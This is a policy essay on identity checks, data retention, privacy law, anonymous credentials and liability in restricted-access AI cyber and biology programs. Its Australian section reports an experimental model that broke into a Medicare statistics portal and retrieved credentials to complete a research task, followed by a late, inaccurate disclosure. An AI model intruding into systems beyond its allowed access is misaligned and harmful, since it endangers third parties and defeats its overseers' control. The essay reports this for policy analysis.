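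Private lawsuits have affected far more chats than criminal warrants have. In 2025 the court in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes that logs already saved remained accessible. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news organizations 20 million anonymized conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported an order for 88 million more output logs in March.

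A similar order in July, in a case about song lyrics, requires Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Once a company has saved records for a copyright case, police with a warrant can ask for them too. OpenAI said in 2025 that its own preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, so a contract not to store prompts gave more protection than a promise to delete them later.

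### Keeping less, or keeping it elsewhere

Zero data retention protects prompts best, because a preservation request applies only to records that exist. The provider still has the application file, payment details and login times, and a wiretap order could capture prompts as they arrive. The provider also loses the history it needs to notice a slow attack or a stolen login.

Keeping logs for less time exposes fewer flaws but makes some attacks harder to detect. Suppose a firm finds one flaw a day and its clients take two months to repair half of those outstanding. At any time, a five-year log would describe about 87 unrepaired flaws, a 30-day log about 25, and a seven-day log about seven. Cutting retention from 30 days to seven would therefore remove nearly three quarters of what a spy could use. But any monitor that needs to see a whole job at once would then miss an attacker who spread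 the job over two weeks.

With customer-held storage, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a government goes to the customer first. Anthropic already asks agencies to contact the customer first where possible, and a customer that receives the demand directly can hire a lawyer. But a security firm in country B then depends on that country's courts, which may be weaker than American ones. It is also an open question whether an American court would decide that a provider still controls a customer's files if its software can analyze them.

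Automated monitoring continues, but the provider's staff can't normally check an alert against the exchange that triggered it. The alerts are also records, and a note that an account triggered a severe cyber warning on a certain date could interest an investigator even without the prompt. A government might also try to make the provider search customers' files for something other than misuse, such as the name of a particular bank, since the search system would already exist.

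Encryption protects records from a state's demand only if the provider lacks the key. A messaging company can carry messages it can't read, but a model has to process the prompt in readable form. Special hardware can shield the prompt from the provider's staff during processing, and a classifier inside the same hardware can still send alerts. However, human reviewers lose access to the prompt, as they do when customers hold the keys.

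Governments may also object to the encryption itself. Britain can order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after Britain reportedly used this power against it.

Regional hosting barely hinders monitoring, because the provider can examine logs in Frankfurt as easily as in Virginia. That same access means regional hosting offers little protection against an American warrant, and it also makes the data easier for German police to obtain. A European company that ran the model on its own servers, with no American parent and no American access to the logs, would be much harder for a US court to reach. The American developer would then have to trust that company to catch misuse.

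Keeping only suspicious exchanges would be a workable compromise for most customers, but it would work badly for penetration testers, whose authorized requests look like attacks. A classifier strict enough to catch a thief using a tester's account would also flag much of the tester's own work. The provider would then end up storing the exploits and client details that a foreign agency would most like to read.

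## What verification costs in privacy, and what could reduce it

Even without a government order, a member's file can cause harm if thieves steal it. Some researchers will choose not to create one. Suppose again that country B is Portugal, and the tester applies alone for Anthropic's Defense Access on a personal plan. The tester photographs a passport, takes a selfie, describes the work, and from then on leaves a record of prompts and answers.

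### One applicant's file

The passport image and selfie go to Persona. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store them. Under European privacy law, Anthropic is still the controller, meaning it decides how the data is used and for how long, and Persona is a processor, which follows the controller's instructions.

Persona also measures the face in both pictures to see whether they match. Under its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona destroys these face scans when the check is finished or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on what the client wants. Anthropic's help page doesn't give a retention period. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but has since removed that sentence. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026)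 has no fixed period for identity data either, only general criteria such as safety and legal duties.

The same vendor, Persona, keeps data for a much shorter period when ChatGPT users prove their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. Users may also cover the document number before photographing the ID. A cyber program has better reasons to keep records, since it may have to identify a member months after an attack, but it could usually do that with a name and document number, without the face scan.

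Persona mainly uses data centers in the United States and Germany. It lists 17 outside companies that may process the data, ten of which are required for every client's checks. All 17 do this work in the United States, and Google Cloud also does it in Germany. The list includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which extract information from documents when a client's services require it. A passport submitted to one of these two companies could therefore pass through the other's model, though neither says whether this happens in its own program.

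The description of the tester's work goes to Anthropic itself, and applicants cannot edit or cancel an application after submitting it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a new section on verification data that covers only consumer accounts, so a firm applying through a business plan has to check its contract instead. According to the text archived by ConductAtlas, Anthropic published that policy on June 8, four days before the order barring foreign nationals, so the order did not prompt the new section.

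Logs of flagged exchanges last longest. On personal plans, Anthropic may keep these exchanges for two years and their safety scores for seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| Item | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Passport image and selfie | Persona, for Anthropic | Anthropic decides, with no period on its help page |
| Face scan | Persona, for Anthropic | Until the check ends, or up to three years after last contact |
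| Description of work | Anthropic | No period on the program page |
| Prompts and answers on a personal plan | Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, or two years if flagged |
| Safety scores for flagged sessions | Anthropic | Up to seven years |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), written for business customers who previously had zero data retention, states that staff cannot read their conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. This protects reasonably well against a curious employee but less well against a thief who gets a reviewer's login, because the log records the intrusion without preventing it.

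### What the law gives the applicant

The EU's GDPR covers the Portuguese tester's whole file and is strictest about the face scan. As PPC Land notes, it treats biometric data as a special category. A company generally needs explicit, freely given consent to use such data to identify someone, and whether consent is freely given is debatable when refusing means losing access to the tool. The company must also tell people how long it will keep their data, or at least how it decides that. The tester can complain to the Portuguese regulator for free.

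The toughest American law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to obtain written consent and publish a retention schedule. They must destroy face scans once the scans have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year period probably comes from this rule. Entrust's *Biometric Data Policy* (2024) cites similar laws as a reason for its publication.

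People in Illinois can sue a company without proving harm, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Since 2024 each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. Few people would hire a lawyer over $1,000, so the law has mostly been effective through class actions, and under Persona's policy US residents give up the right to bring or join them. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

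None of this helps a tester in a country with no privacy law. Illinois's act generally applies only to events that happen mainly in Illinois, and the GDPR mostly protects people who are in Europe or who deal with companies established there. Such a tester isn't a party to the contract between Anthropic and Persona but depends on it for protection.

### A theft at Discord and an exposure at Persona

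In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers might have seen the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. A vendor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages, SecurityWeek reported. The hackers also took names, email addresses, billing information and messages to customer support. They claimed to have more than two million ID photos, a figure Discord has not confirmed.

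Discord blamed 5CA, a customer support company. The privacy software company Proton reported that 5CA denied handling IDs for Discord or being hacked, but conceded that human error might have played a part. The stolen documents were ones that people had sent in to dispute an automated decision. Appeals are good for applicants' rights, but they let more people see applicants' passports. Human review for rejected foreigners would make admission to AI services fairer, but companies that add it will have to protect the documents applicants submit.

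Discord then tested Persona as a vendor for its age checks. Fortune (2026) reported that the partnership lasted less than a month and had ended when three researchers found a different problem at Persona in February 2026. Persona had left source maps, which turn a web page's compressed code back into readable code, open to anyone on a test site. Fortune reported that nearly 2,500 files were accessible. The exposed code included software that could compare faces with watchlists.

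Persona says in its *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that it disabled the site within an hour of learning about the researchers' post and that no customer data leaked. An update to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) adds Persona's statement that no client uses all 269 checks its software offers. The exposure embarrassed Persona and revealed a lot about its product, but it was much less serious than the theft at Discord. Neither incident involved documents from an AI company's access program.

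A similar theft from such a program would probably hurt each victim more. A Discord user's stolen ID is mainly useful for fraud, while a penetration tester's file would also interest foreign spies. Even after replacing the passport, the tester could still be identified from the facial data in the file.

### The people with most to lose

Researchers who live under a hostile government face the largest risk. Persona may check an applicant's details against outside sources, including national ID registries. It doesn't tell these sources why it is checking, but if a dissident's home government runs the registry, officials might still notice that a foreign identity company looked the person up. Persona's sources vary by country, according to its policy, which doesn't list the ones used in each.

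Security researchers who work under pseudonyms give up some privacy when they verify their identity, even if nobody steals their records. Many have good reasons for using a pseudonym, since companies sometimes threaten or sue people who find flaws in their systems. The three people who found Persona's exposed code published under handles. In vmfunc (2026), one of them printed a friendly email from Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, thanking her for reporting the problem. Song didn't need her legal name to fix it, but Anthropic requires legal names for its program and tells applicants that the name on their evidence should match the person it is verifying. A researcher with ten years of published work under a handle may have to choose between using that work as evidence and keeping the handle separate from their legal identity.

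Other people cannot supply what the companies ask for. Both companies refuse expired documents, which shuts out a refugee whose embassy will not renew a passport, unless the country of refuge has issued an acceptable card. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company accepts residence permits, which helps. OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organization, which is awkward for a consultant who works for two firms. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who had had access since April, opened a second account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff, passed Persona's check again, and was refused. This is one person's account, but it shows how someone can hand over the same documents twice and be granted access only the first time.

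For emigrants from unsupported countries, the passport also reveals a nationality that may count against them.

Some people leave rather than verify their identity. In the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, one developer cancelled a recurring payment and another wrote, "I'm tired of giving out my ID". Some Discord users objected to Persona because of its ties to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund also backs Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. We can't tell from forum complaints how many qualified defenders stay away, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many people abandon the check.

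Evidence from age checks on pornography sites suggests that verification could drive many users to services that don't require it. In a 2025 paper on American states that required these checks, Lang and colleagues found that searches for the largest compliant site fell by about half, while searches for its largest non-compliant rival rose by nearly as much. The comparison is imperfect because the compliant site blocked users in most of those states instead of checking their ages. AI users also have an alternative in open-weight models, which they can use without ID.

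Logs can also change what people do after they join. Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, although reading them was legal. A verified biologist might likewise avoid asking an awkward but useful question about a toxin. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in an AI access program.

### Whether the checks stay with the dangerous functions

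One reply is that people who want help writing exploits should expect more scrutiny than people who want a recipe. Pharmacists and locksmiths accept background checks in many places, and a hospital's safety matters more than a stranger's privacy. This reply is convincing up to a point, and it justifies asking the tester for a passport before unlocking Red Team Access. By Wybitul's argument, an honest user loses nothing if the alternative was a refusal.

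Current schemes go further than that and can affect even a programmer who has never written an exploit. Anthropic may also ask for ID as part of "routine platform integrity checks", which may be unrelated to cyber or biology. OpenAI may require verification for "certain products, features, models, or programs", and since 2025 it has asked for ID before giving access to some general-purpose models. The 30-day retention rule for Fable covers a model that anyone can buy.

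There is a decent case for the wider checks, because a provider that verifies only users of its highest tier would miss the thousands of false accounts that Anthropic says helped Chinese companies copy Claude. But a passport and a face scan are an intrusive way to catch bulk fraud, especially when a payment card or a hardware key might prevent much of it. Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs. To let outsiders judge that, both companies could publish how many identity checks they run for restricted functions and how many for everything else.

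### Proving one fact at a time

Biometric Update reported Song as saying that a company that verifies identity may need to know who someone is, but ideally "should NOT know what you're doing". The other half of this idea is that the AI company knows what the user is doing but not who the user is, and cryptographers have worked on that half since the 1980s.

Suppose the tester wants to prove the statement "accredited tester, not on a sanctions list". The simplest method for the first half works like this:

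1. An accreditation body examines the tester and writes a record containing a name, birth date, nationality, certificate and expiry date. The record also contains a public key, whose secret partner never leaves the tester's phone.
2. The body adds a different random number to each entry and runs each through a hash function, which turns text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. It signs the list of codes.
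3. The provider asks for proof of accreditation and sends a fresh random challenge.
4. The phone sends back the certificate and expiry entries with their random numbers, the signed list of codes, and the challenge signed with the secret key.
5. The provider recomputes the codes for those two entries, finds them in the list, and checks both signatures.

The provider now knows that the accreditation body vouched for whoever holds this phone. It sees only the codes for the name and birth date. Without the random numbers, the provider could hash all of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century and look for a match.

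In this version, the signed list is the same every time, so two AI companies that compared the lists they received could tell they had the same customer. One fix is to give the phone many single-use records. A better one is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the phone prove to a company that it holds a properly signed, unexpired record without showing the signature. Each proof looks new, so the companies can't match them.

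The second half of the statement, that the tester is not on a sanctions list, is harder to prove because it is a negative and the lists keep changing. Searching a list also takes judgement about spelling, so whoever does it has to know the tester's name. A bank could run the search and sign a statement that is valid for one day. The phone would then have to prove that both records belong to the same person, because otherwise the tester could use a friend's clean result.

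Even a perfect proof hides only what is in the credential. The provider still sees the user's network address and usually a payment card. If the accreditation body has certified only four people in Portugal, knowing that a user there is accredited nearly identifies them.

### The European wallet

The EU is the largest place to try this. Under a regulation adopted in 2024, every member state must offer citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official ID and other credentials, and it is voluntary and free for individuals. Users can choose which facts to show. Professional bodies can issue credentials for the wallet, so it could hold a tester's accreditation alongside a national ID. Companies that accept the wallet may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user, which would suit researchers who work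 under a handle.

The early technical design relied on signed lists of codes like the one above. In 2024 a group of well-known cryptographers objected that these lists would let companies track people from one service to another, and recommended anonymous credentials instead. Zero-knowledge proofs were hard to use in practice because phones' secure chips and government systems use an older kind of signature that is awkward to prove things about. Frigo and shelat, two researchers at Google, showed how to work with these signatures, and their proof for a standard mobile ID took about 1.2 seconds on a phone. Google released the code in July 2025. The same month, the European Commission published a design for an age-check app that can prove a person is over 18 without revealing anything else.

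Interest in digital identity wallets extends beyond the EU. Biometric Update reported this autumn that an Israeli committee had drafted a plan for a national wallet, and that the World Bank was advising governments on how to build systems around their wallets. None of these projects was designed for AI access, and it is much easier to prove that someone is over 18 than that they are a trustworthy hacker.

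### What a credential cannot fix

A tester can lend a credential. Locking the secret key inside a phone stops people from copying it, but the tester can still hand over the phone or answer authentication challenges remotely for a paying customer. Anonymity makes this more tempting because lenders no longer risk their reputations. The phone can limit the damage by giving each provider its own stable code for the user. Anthropic could then limit or block that code's use without knowing whose it is. But OpenAI would see a different code for the same person, so a shared list of expelled members, which would help providers most, would no longer work.

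Revoking credentials involves a similar trade-off. If the accreditation body publishes a list of cancelled credentials and each credential has a fixed place on it, that place identifies the user. Credentials that expire quickly make the list unnecessary. With weekly renewal, an expelled tester keeps access for up to seven days. Daily renewal cuts this to one day, but the accreditation body then sees who is active each day, and every tester loses access if its servers go down.

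A provider also has to be able to identify a tester who attacks a hospital. The usual proposal is to encrypt the tester's name with a trustee's key and have the tester's phone prove that the encrypted name matches the signed record. The provider stores the encrypted name but cannot read it, and the trustee decrypts it if there is good evidence of an attack. However, a state can order the trustee to decrypt it for less legitimate reasons. Splitting the key between trustees in two countries would prevent either government from acting alone, but police with legitimate requests would also need both trustees, which would slow them down.

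A bigger privacy gap is that anonymous verification doesn't protect the prompts stored in logs. A tester who proves accreditation anonymously and then pastes in a client's source code has identified the client, and probably the firm.

Finally, the provider has to accept the issuer. Within the EU, a German company will be able to check official lists to see which Portuguese issuers to trust. An American AI company would have to decide for itself whether an accreditation body in country B is careful, as it does with paper certificates today. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital IDs, so a Portuguese tester with a working wallet would still have to photograph a physical document.

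## When the victim is in a third country

After the attack, the hospital in country C has clearer duties to report than the provider whose model wrote the exploit. If country C is in the EU, the NIS2 directive on network security requires the hospital to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The provider may have no duty to notify the hospital, and at first neither may know that a model was involved.

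### Ten days to find the account

The hospital's investigators find an attack program on one of its servers. They may be unable to tell from the code which model wrote it, or whether any model did. They can send a copy to the large AI companies and ask them to search their stored answers for a match. The companies have their own reasons to find out whether their models wrote it, but no law appears to require an American company to run that search for a foreign hospital.

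Suppose the tester's account produced the exploit 20 days before the attack. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, investigators have ten days to suspect that a model was involved, identify the provider, and get the records preserved. The hospital will probably spend those days restoring its systems. The provider may keep flagged exchanges much longer, so whether the evidence survives may depend largely on whether a classifier flagged the exchange at the time.

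### Whom the provider has to tell

Even if the provider finds the account, it probably would not have to report the hospital attack under California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. For misuse, it mainly covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even at that scale, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, which excludes an attack that a tester directs step by step.

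New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but has a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act is broader, covering incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A patient's death during the shutdown could therefore count even if the hospital fully recovered.

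| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would the hospital attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | Probably not, if a person directed it |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, member states' authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice | Probably, if patients died or were badly hurt in the EU; less clear elsewhere |

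None of these laws clearly requires a provider to notify a foreign victim or a government outside the state or bloc that passed the law. California's 24-hour rule comes closest, because the "appropriate" authority could conceivably be a foreign police force, but the law doesn't say so. California officials may pass reports to the federal government but have no duty to pass them to country C.

The provider could warn the hospital voluntarily. If the Stored Communications Act covers prompts, it allows the provider to give the hospital the account holder's name and login times, but generally not the prompts. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the provider may give prompts to American police. The act's definition of a government body excludes foreign ones, so police in country C would normally have to get the prompts through American authorities.

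The access contracts don't fill this gap. Neither OpenAI nor the tester's firm promises in the cyber terms to tell a victim about misuse.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

The best-documented case of late notice involved an AI agent that OpenAI was training, not a verified user. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figures, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and searched internal files for them. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

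Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard nine days after that, so some of the delay was Australia's. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public security tips that staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the email.

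The email was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of this, but the company's public statement less than three weeks later said the model had retrieved some. The error matters because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has less reason to change them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and that it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A notice in mid-August might have contained even more mistakes, but Services Australia could have started fixing the vulnerability a month earlier.

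The hospital in country C would be easier to help in one respect, because a shutdown is easier to notice than a quiet intrusion. Australia had the advantage in most other respects. It is a close American ally with a capable cyber agency, and OpenAI had no customer's secrets to protect and still had its training records. If a customer had caused the breach, OpenAI might already have deleted the prompts by the time a review reached the breach 54 days later.

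In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, which is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. That wording suits a rogue agent, but it less clearly covers a model that followed a verified tester's instructions. Bot Mutiny also cites the Guardian as saying that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty over the Medicare breach.

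The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it. A duty to notify Australia would not help country C, which would have to pass its own law and then get an American company to obey it.

### Evidence from two countries

To prosecute, country C needs the prompts from the United States and the tester's devices from country B. The main treaty for sharing such evidence is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which has about 80 members, including the United States but not Russia, China or India. Members must make hacking a crime and keep a contact point open at all hours. If country C is a member, its police can ask the American contact point to have the provider's records preserved for at least 60 days, and they should stay preserved while the United States considers a formal request for them. This is the fastest way to keep the records from being deleted after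 30 days.

To obtain the frozen records, country C sends a request for mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence for another. The US Justice Department reviews the request, and an American prosecutor then asks a judge for a warrant. In 2014 the convention's committee found that such requests typically took 6 to 24 months. In 2013 a White House review group put the American average at about ten months. These figures are old, and urgent cases can move faster. Country C would also need to send country B its request at the same time, since waiting for the prompts first could double the delay.

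A second protocol to the convention, opened for signature in 2022, would let police in one member state directly ask a provider in another for an account holder's identity, but not for their prompts. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and in early 2025 it had two, from Japan and Serbia.

The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually cover more countries. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts only three as of December 4, along with 96 signatures. According to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, it takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The United States hasn't signed, so even once in force the convention would not oblige it to hand over the provider's logs. The convention could still help country C get the tester's laptop if country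 B had joined.

The UN Cybercrime Convention's wording is technologically neutral, so it can cover hacking with an AI model as well as hacking by hand, Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* They also describe a Chinese proposal for a supplementary protocol, under which companies that supply technical support, advertising or payment services could be liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. An AI provider might count as a supplier of technical support. The proposal also includes new offences for spreading false information with AI, and Russia's draft goes much further, covering "extremism" and historical content. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate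 a protocol.

### What a verified name adds

Verification means the provider's reply can name the tester and the firm, so the police in country B know whom to approach. Without it, country C may wait ten months and receive a throwaway email address and the network address of a VPN. Verification also makes the second protocol's shortcut much more useful, because somebody would have checked the identity it delivers.

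The name doesn't prove who typed the prompts, because a colleague could have borrowed the tester's hardware key. Door records, device logs and an interview could settle the question, and all of those are in country B.

Country B can refuse to help. Many states don't extradite their own citizens. Under the Budapest Convention, a member that refuses for this reason must give the case to its own prosecutors if country C asks, but those prosecutors may decide not to charge anyone.

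A suspect's name can still be useful years later. The United States charged Vyacheslav Penchukov, a Ukrainian, in 2012 over his role in a banking malware gang, but he stayed free until Swiss police arrested him in Geneva in 2022. Switzerland extradited him, and he later pleaded guilty to charges that included a role in an attack that kept a Vermont hospital from providing many critical services for more than two weeks. Country C could similarly publish a warrant and wait for the tester to travel abroad. It could also give the name to other AI providers, which would hinder the tester much sooner.

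If country B's government ordered the attack, the name is much less useful. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the worm that disrupted English hospitals in 2017. North Korea said that no such person existed, and he has never stood trial. A state can also issue genuine passports in false names, or its intelligence service can use an innocent person's documents, so the identity the provider checked might not be the attacker's.

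Even so, the file may help country C with diplomacy or sanctions. If several accounts with papers from the same ministry take part in attacks, that is evidence about the ministry. Such evidence seldom leads to compensation, because governments are usually immune from lawsuits in foreign courts. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer, because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. A hospital outside the United States would have an even weaker case in a US court.

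### Suing the provider

The hospital can sue the tester or the tester's firm, but neither is likely to have enough money to cover the damage. The provider is richer but harder to hold liable. No court appears to have decided a hacking victim's claim against an AI company, so the arguments below rest on older cases.

A court in country C would probably hear the claim because the damage happened there. Collecting the money is harder if the provider has no assets in that country. California courts generally enforce foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. An American company that never dealt with anyone in country C would raise that objection.

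The hospital could avoid the problem by suing in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The provider could then ask the judge to send the case to a more convenient court, and American judges give a foreigner's choice of an American court less weight than an American's. Victims of the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people, sued Union Carbide in the United States. A New York judge sent the cases to India in 1986, on the condition that the company accept the Indian courts' authority. A similar condition would help the hospital by removing the provider's best objection to a judgment from country C.

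The most natural legal theory is that the provider was negligent in unlocking exploit writing for someone who misused it. American courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, but they are more willing when the crime was foreseeable. The provider would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, because it built the access program to prevent it. A better defence is causation. The provider can argue that the attacker would have used GLM-5.3 or another downloadable model instead, and the hospital would have to show that the restricted model made a difference.

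The strength of a claim also depends on the type of loss, because California courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses for negligence. The state's supreme court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses near a gas leak. A patient injured because the intensive care unit's monitors stopped working therefore has a stronger claim than the hospital has for lost income.

EU law makes a similar distinction. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured patients can claim without proving carelessness, and a third party's involvement doesn't by itself reduce the maker's liability. The hospital can't claim for its own losses, because the directive allows claims only by individuals. The patient must still prove that the model was defective, and it is far from obvious that writing an exploit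 is a defect in a model built to write them.

The indemnity in OpenAI's contract gives the hospital no claim of its own, and it covers nothing if the hospital's suit against OpenAI fails. It could help the hospital indirectly, since OpenAI may settle more readily if it expects the firm's insurer to pay. It could also lead OpenAI and the firm to dispute whose carelessness let the attacker in, which might reveal evidence the hospital needs.

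Careful vetting ordinarily helps the provider defend against a negligence claim, because negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A provider that checked the firm, required hardware keys and watched for stolen logins can show a judge those precautions. Bank cases are also encouraging for providers, since American courts have generally refused to let fraud victims who weren't customers sue a bank just because its money-laundering checks were poor.

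A plaintiff can also use the same records against a provider that ignored what it found. In 2015 a Milwaukee jury ordered a gun shop to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers who were shot with a pistol the shop had sold to a man buying it for somebody else. The shop had checked the buyer's papers, but the officers argued that staff had overlooked obvious warning signs. An AI provider that hadn't acted on an alert about the tester's account would be in a similar position. The plaintiff could also compare the provider's conduct with the safety framework that California requires it to publish.

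As with the export rules for hacking tools, courts would encourage providers to monitor less if they punished knowledge more than ignorance. A court could avoid this by asking what a careful provider would have noticed, so that a provider couldn't defend itself by choosing not to monitor. Vetting also creates a legal risk that monitoring alone doesn't, because the provider deliberately removed a safeguard when it admitted the tester. A judge may treat that as the provider's own act instead of a failure to stop someone else.

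### An outbreak across six countries

Suppose instead that someone uses the virologist's account to design a more dangerous virus, and people fall ill in six countries. Doctors may not realize for months that the outbreak was deliberate. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people became ill. Health officials first suspected poor hygiene among food handlers. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his followers. If an investigation took that long, a provider would have deleted any unflagged prompts eleven months before police thought to ask for them.

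The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. This duty depends on signs such as sick people or contaminated goods, not on a worrying prompt on a server in California. The United States left the organization in January 2026, which makes its role in this system less certain. OpenAI's biology terms don't commit the company to alerting a health authority in any country.

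If the virologist's government was behind the attack, the six countries could complain to the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspectorate of its own, and any permanent member of the council can block action.

Victims would have to sue under six legal systems, and the first to win could take most of what the provider and its insurers are able to pay. Nuclear accidents raise the same problem. Treaties from the 1960s make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault, require it to carry insurance, and usually send every claim to the courts of one country. In return, the operator's liability can be capped. Applying these rules to biology would require deciding who counts as the operator. The AI provider, the virologist's institute and the company that made the DNA would each have a reason to name one of the others.
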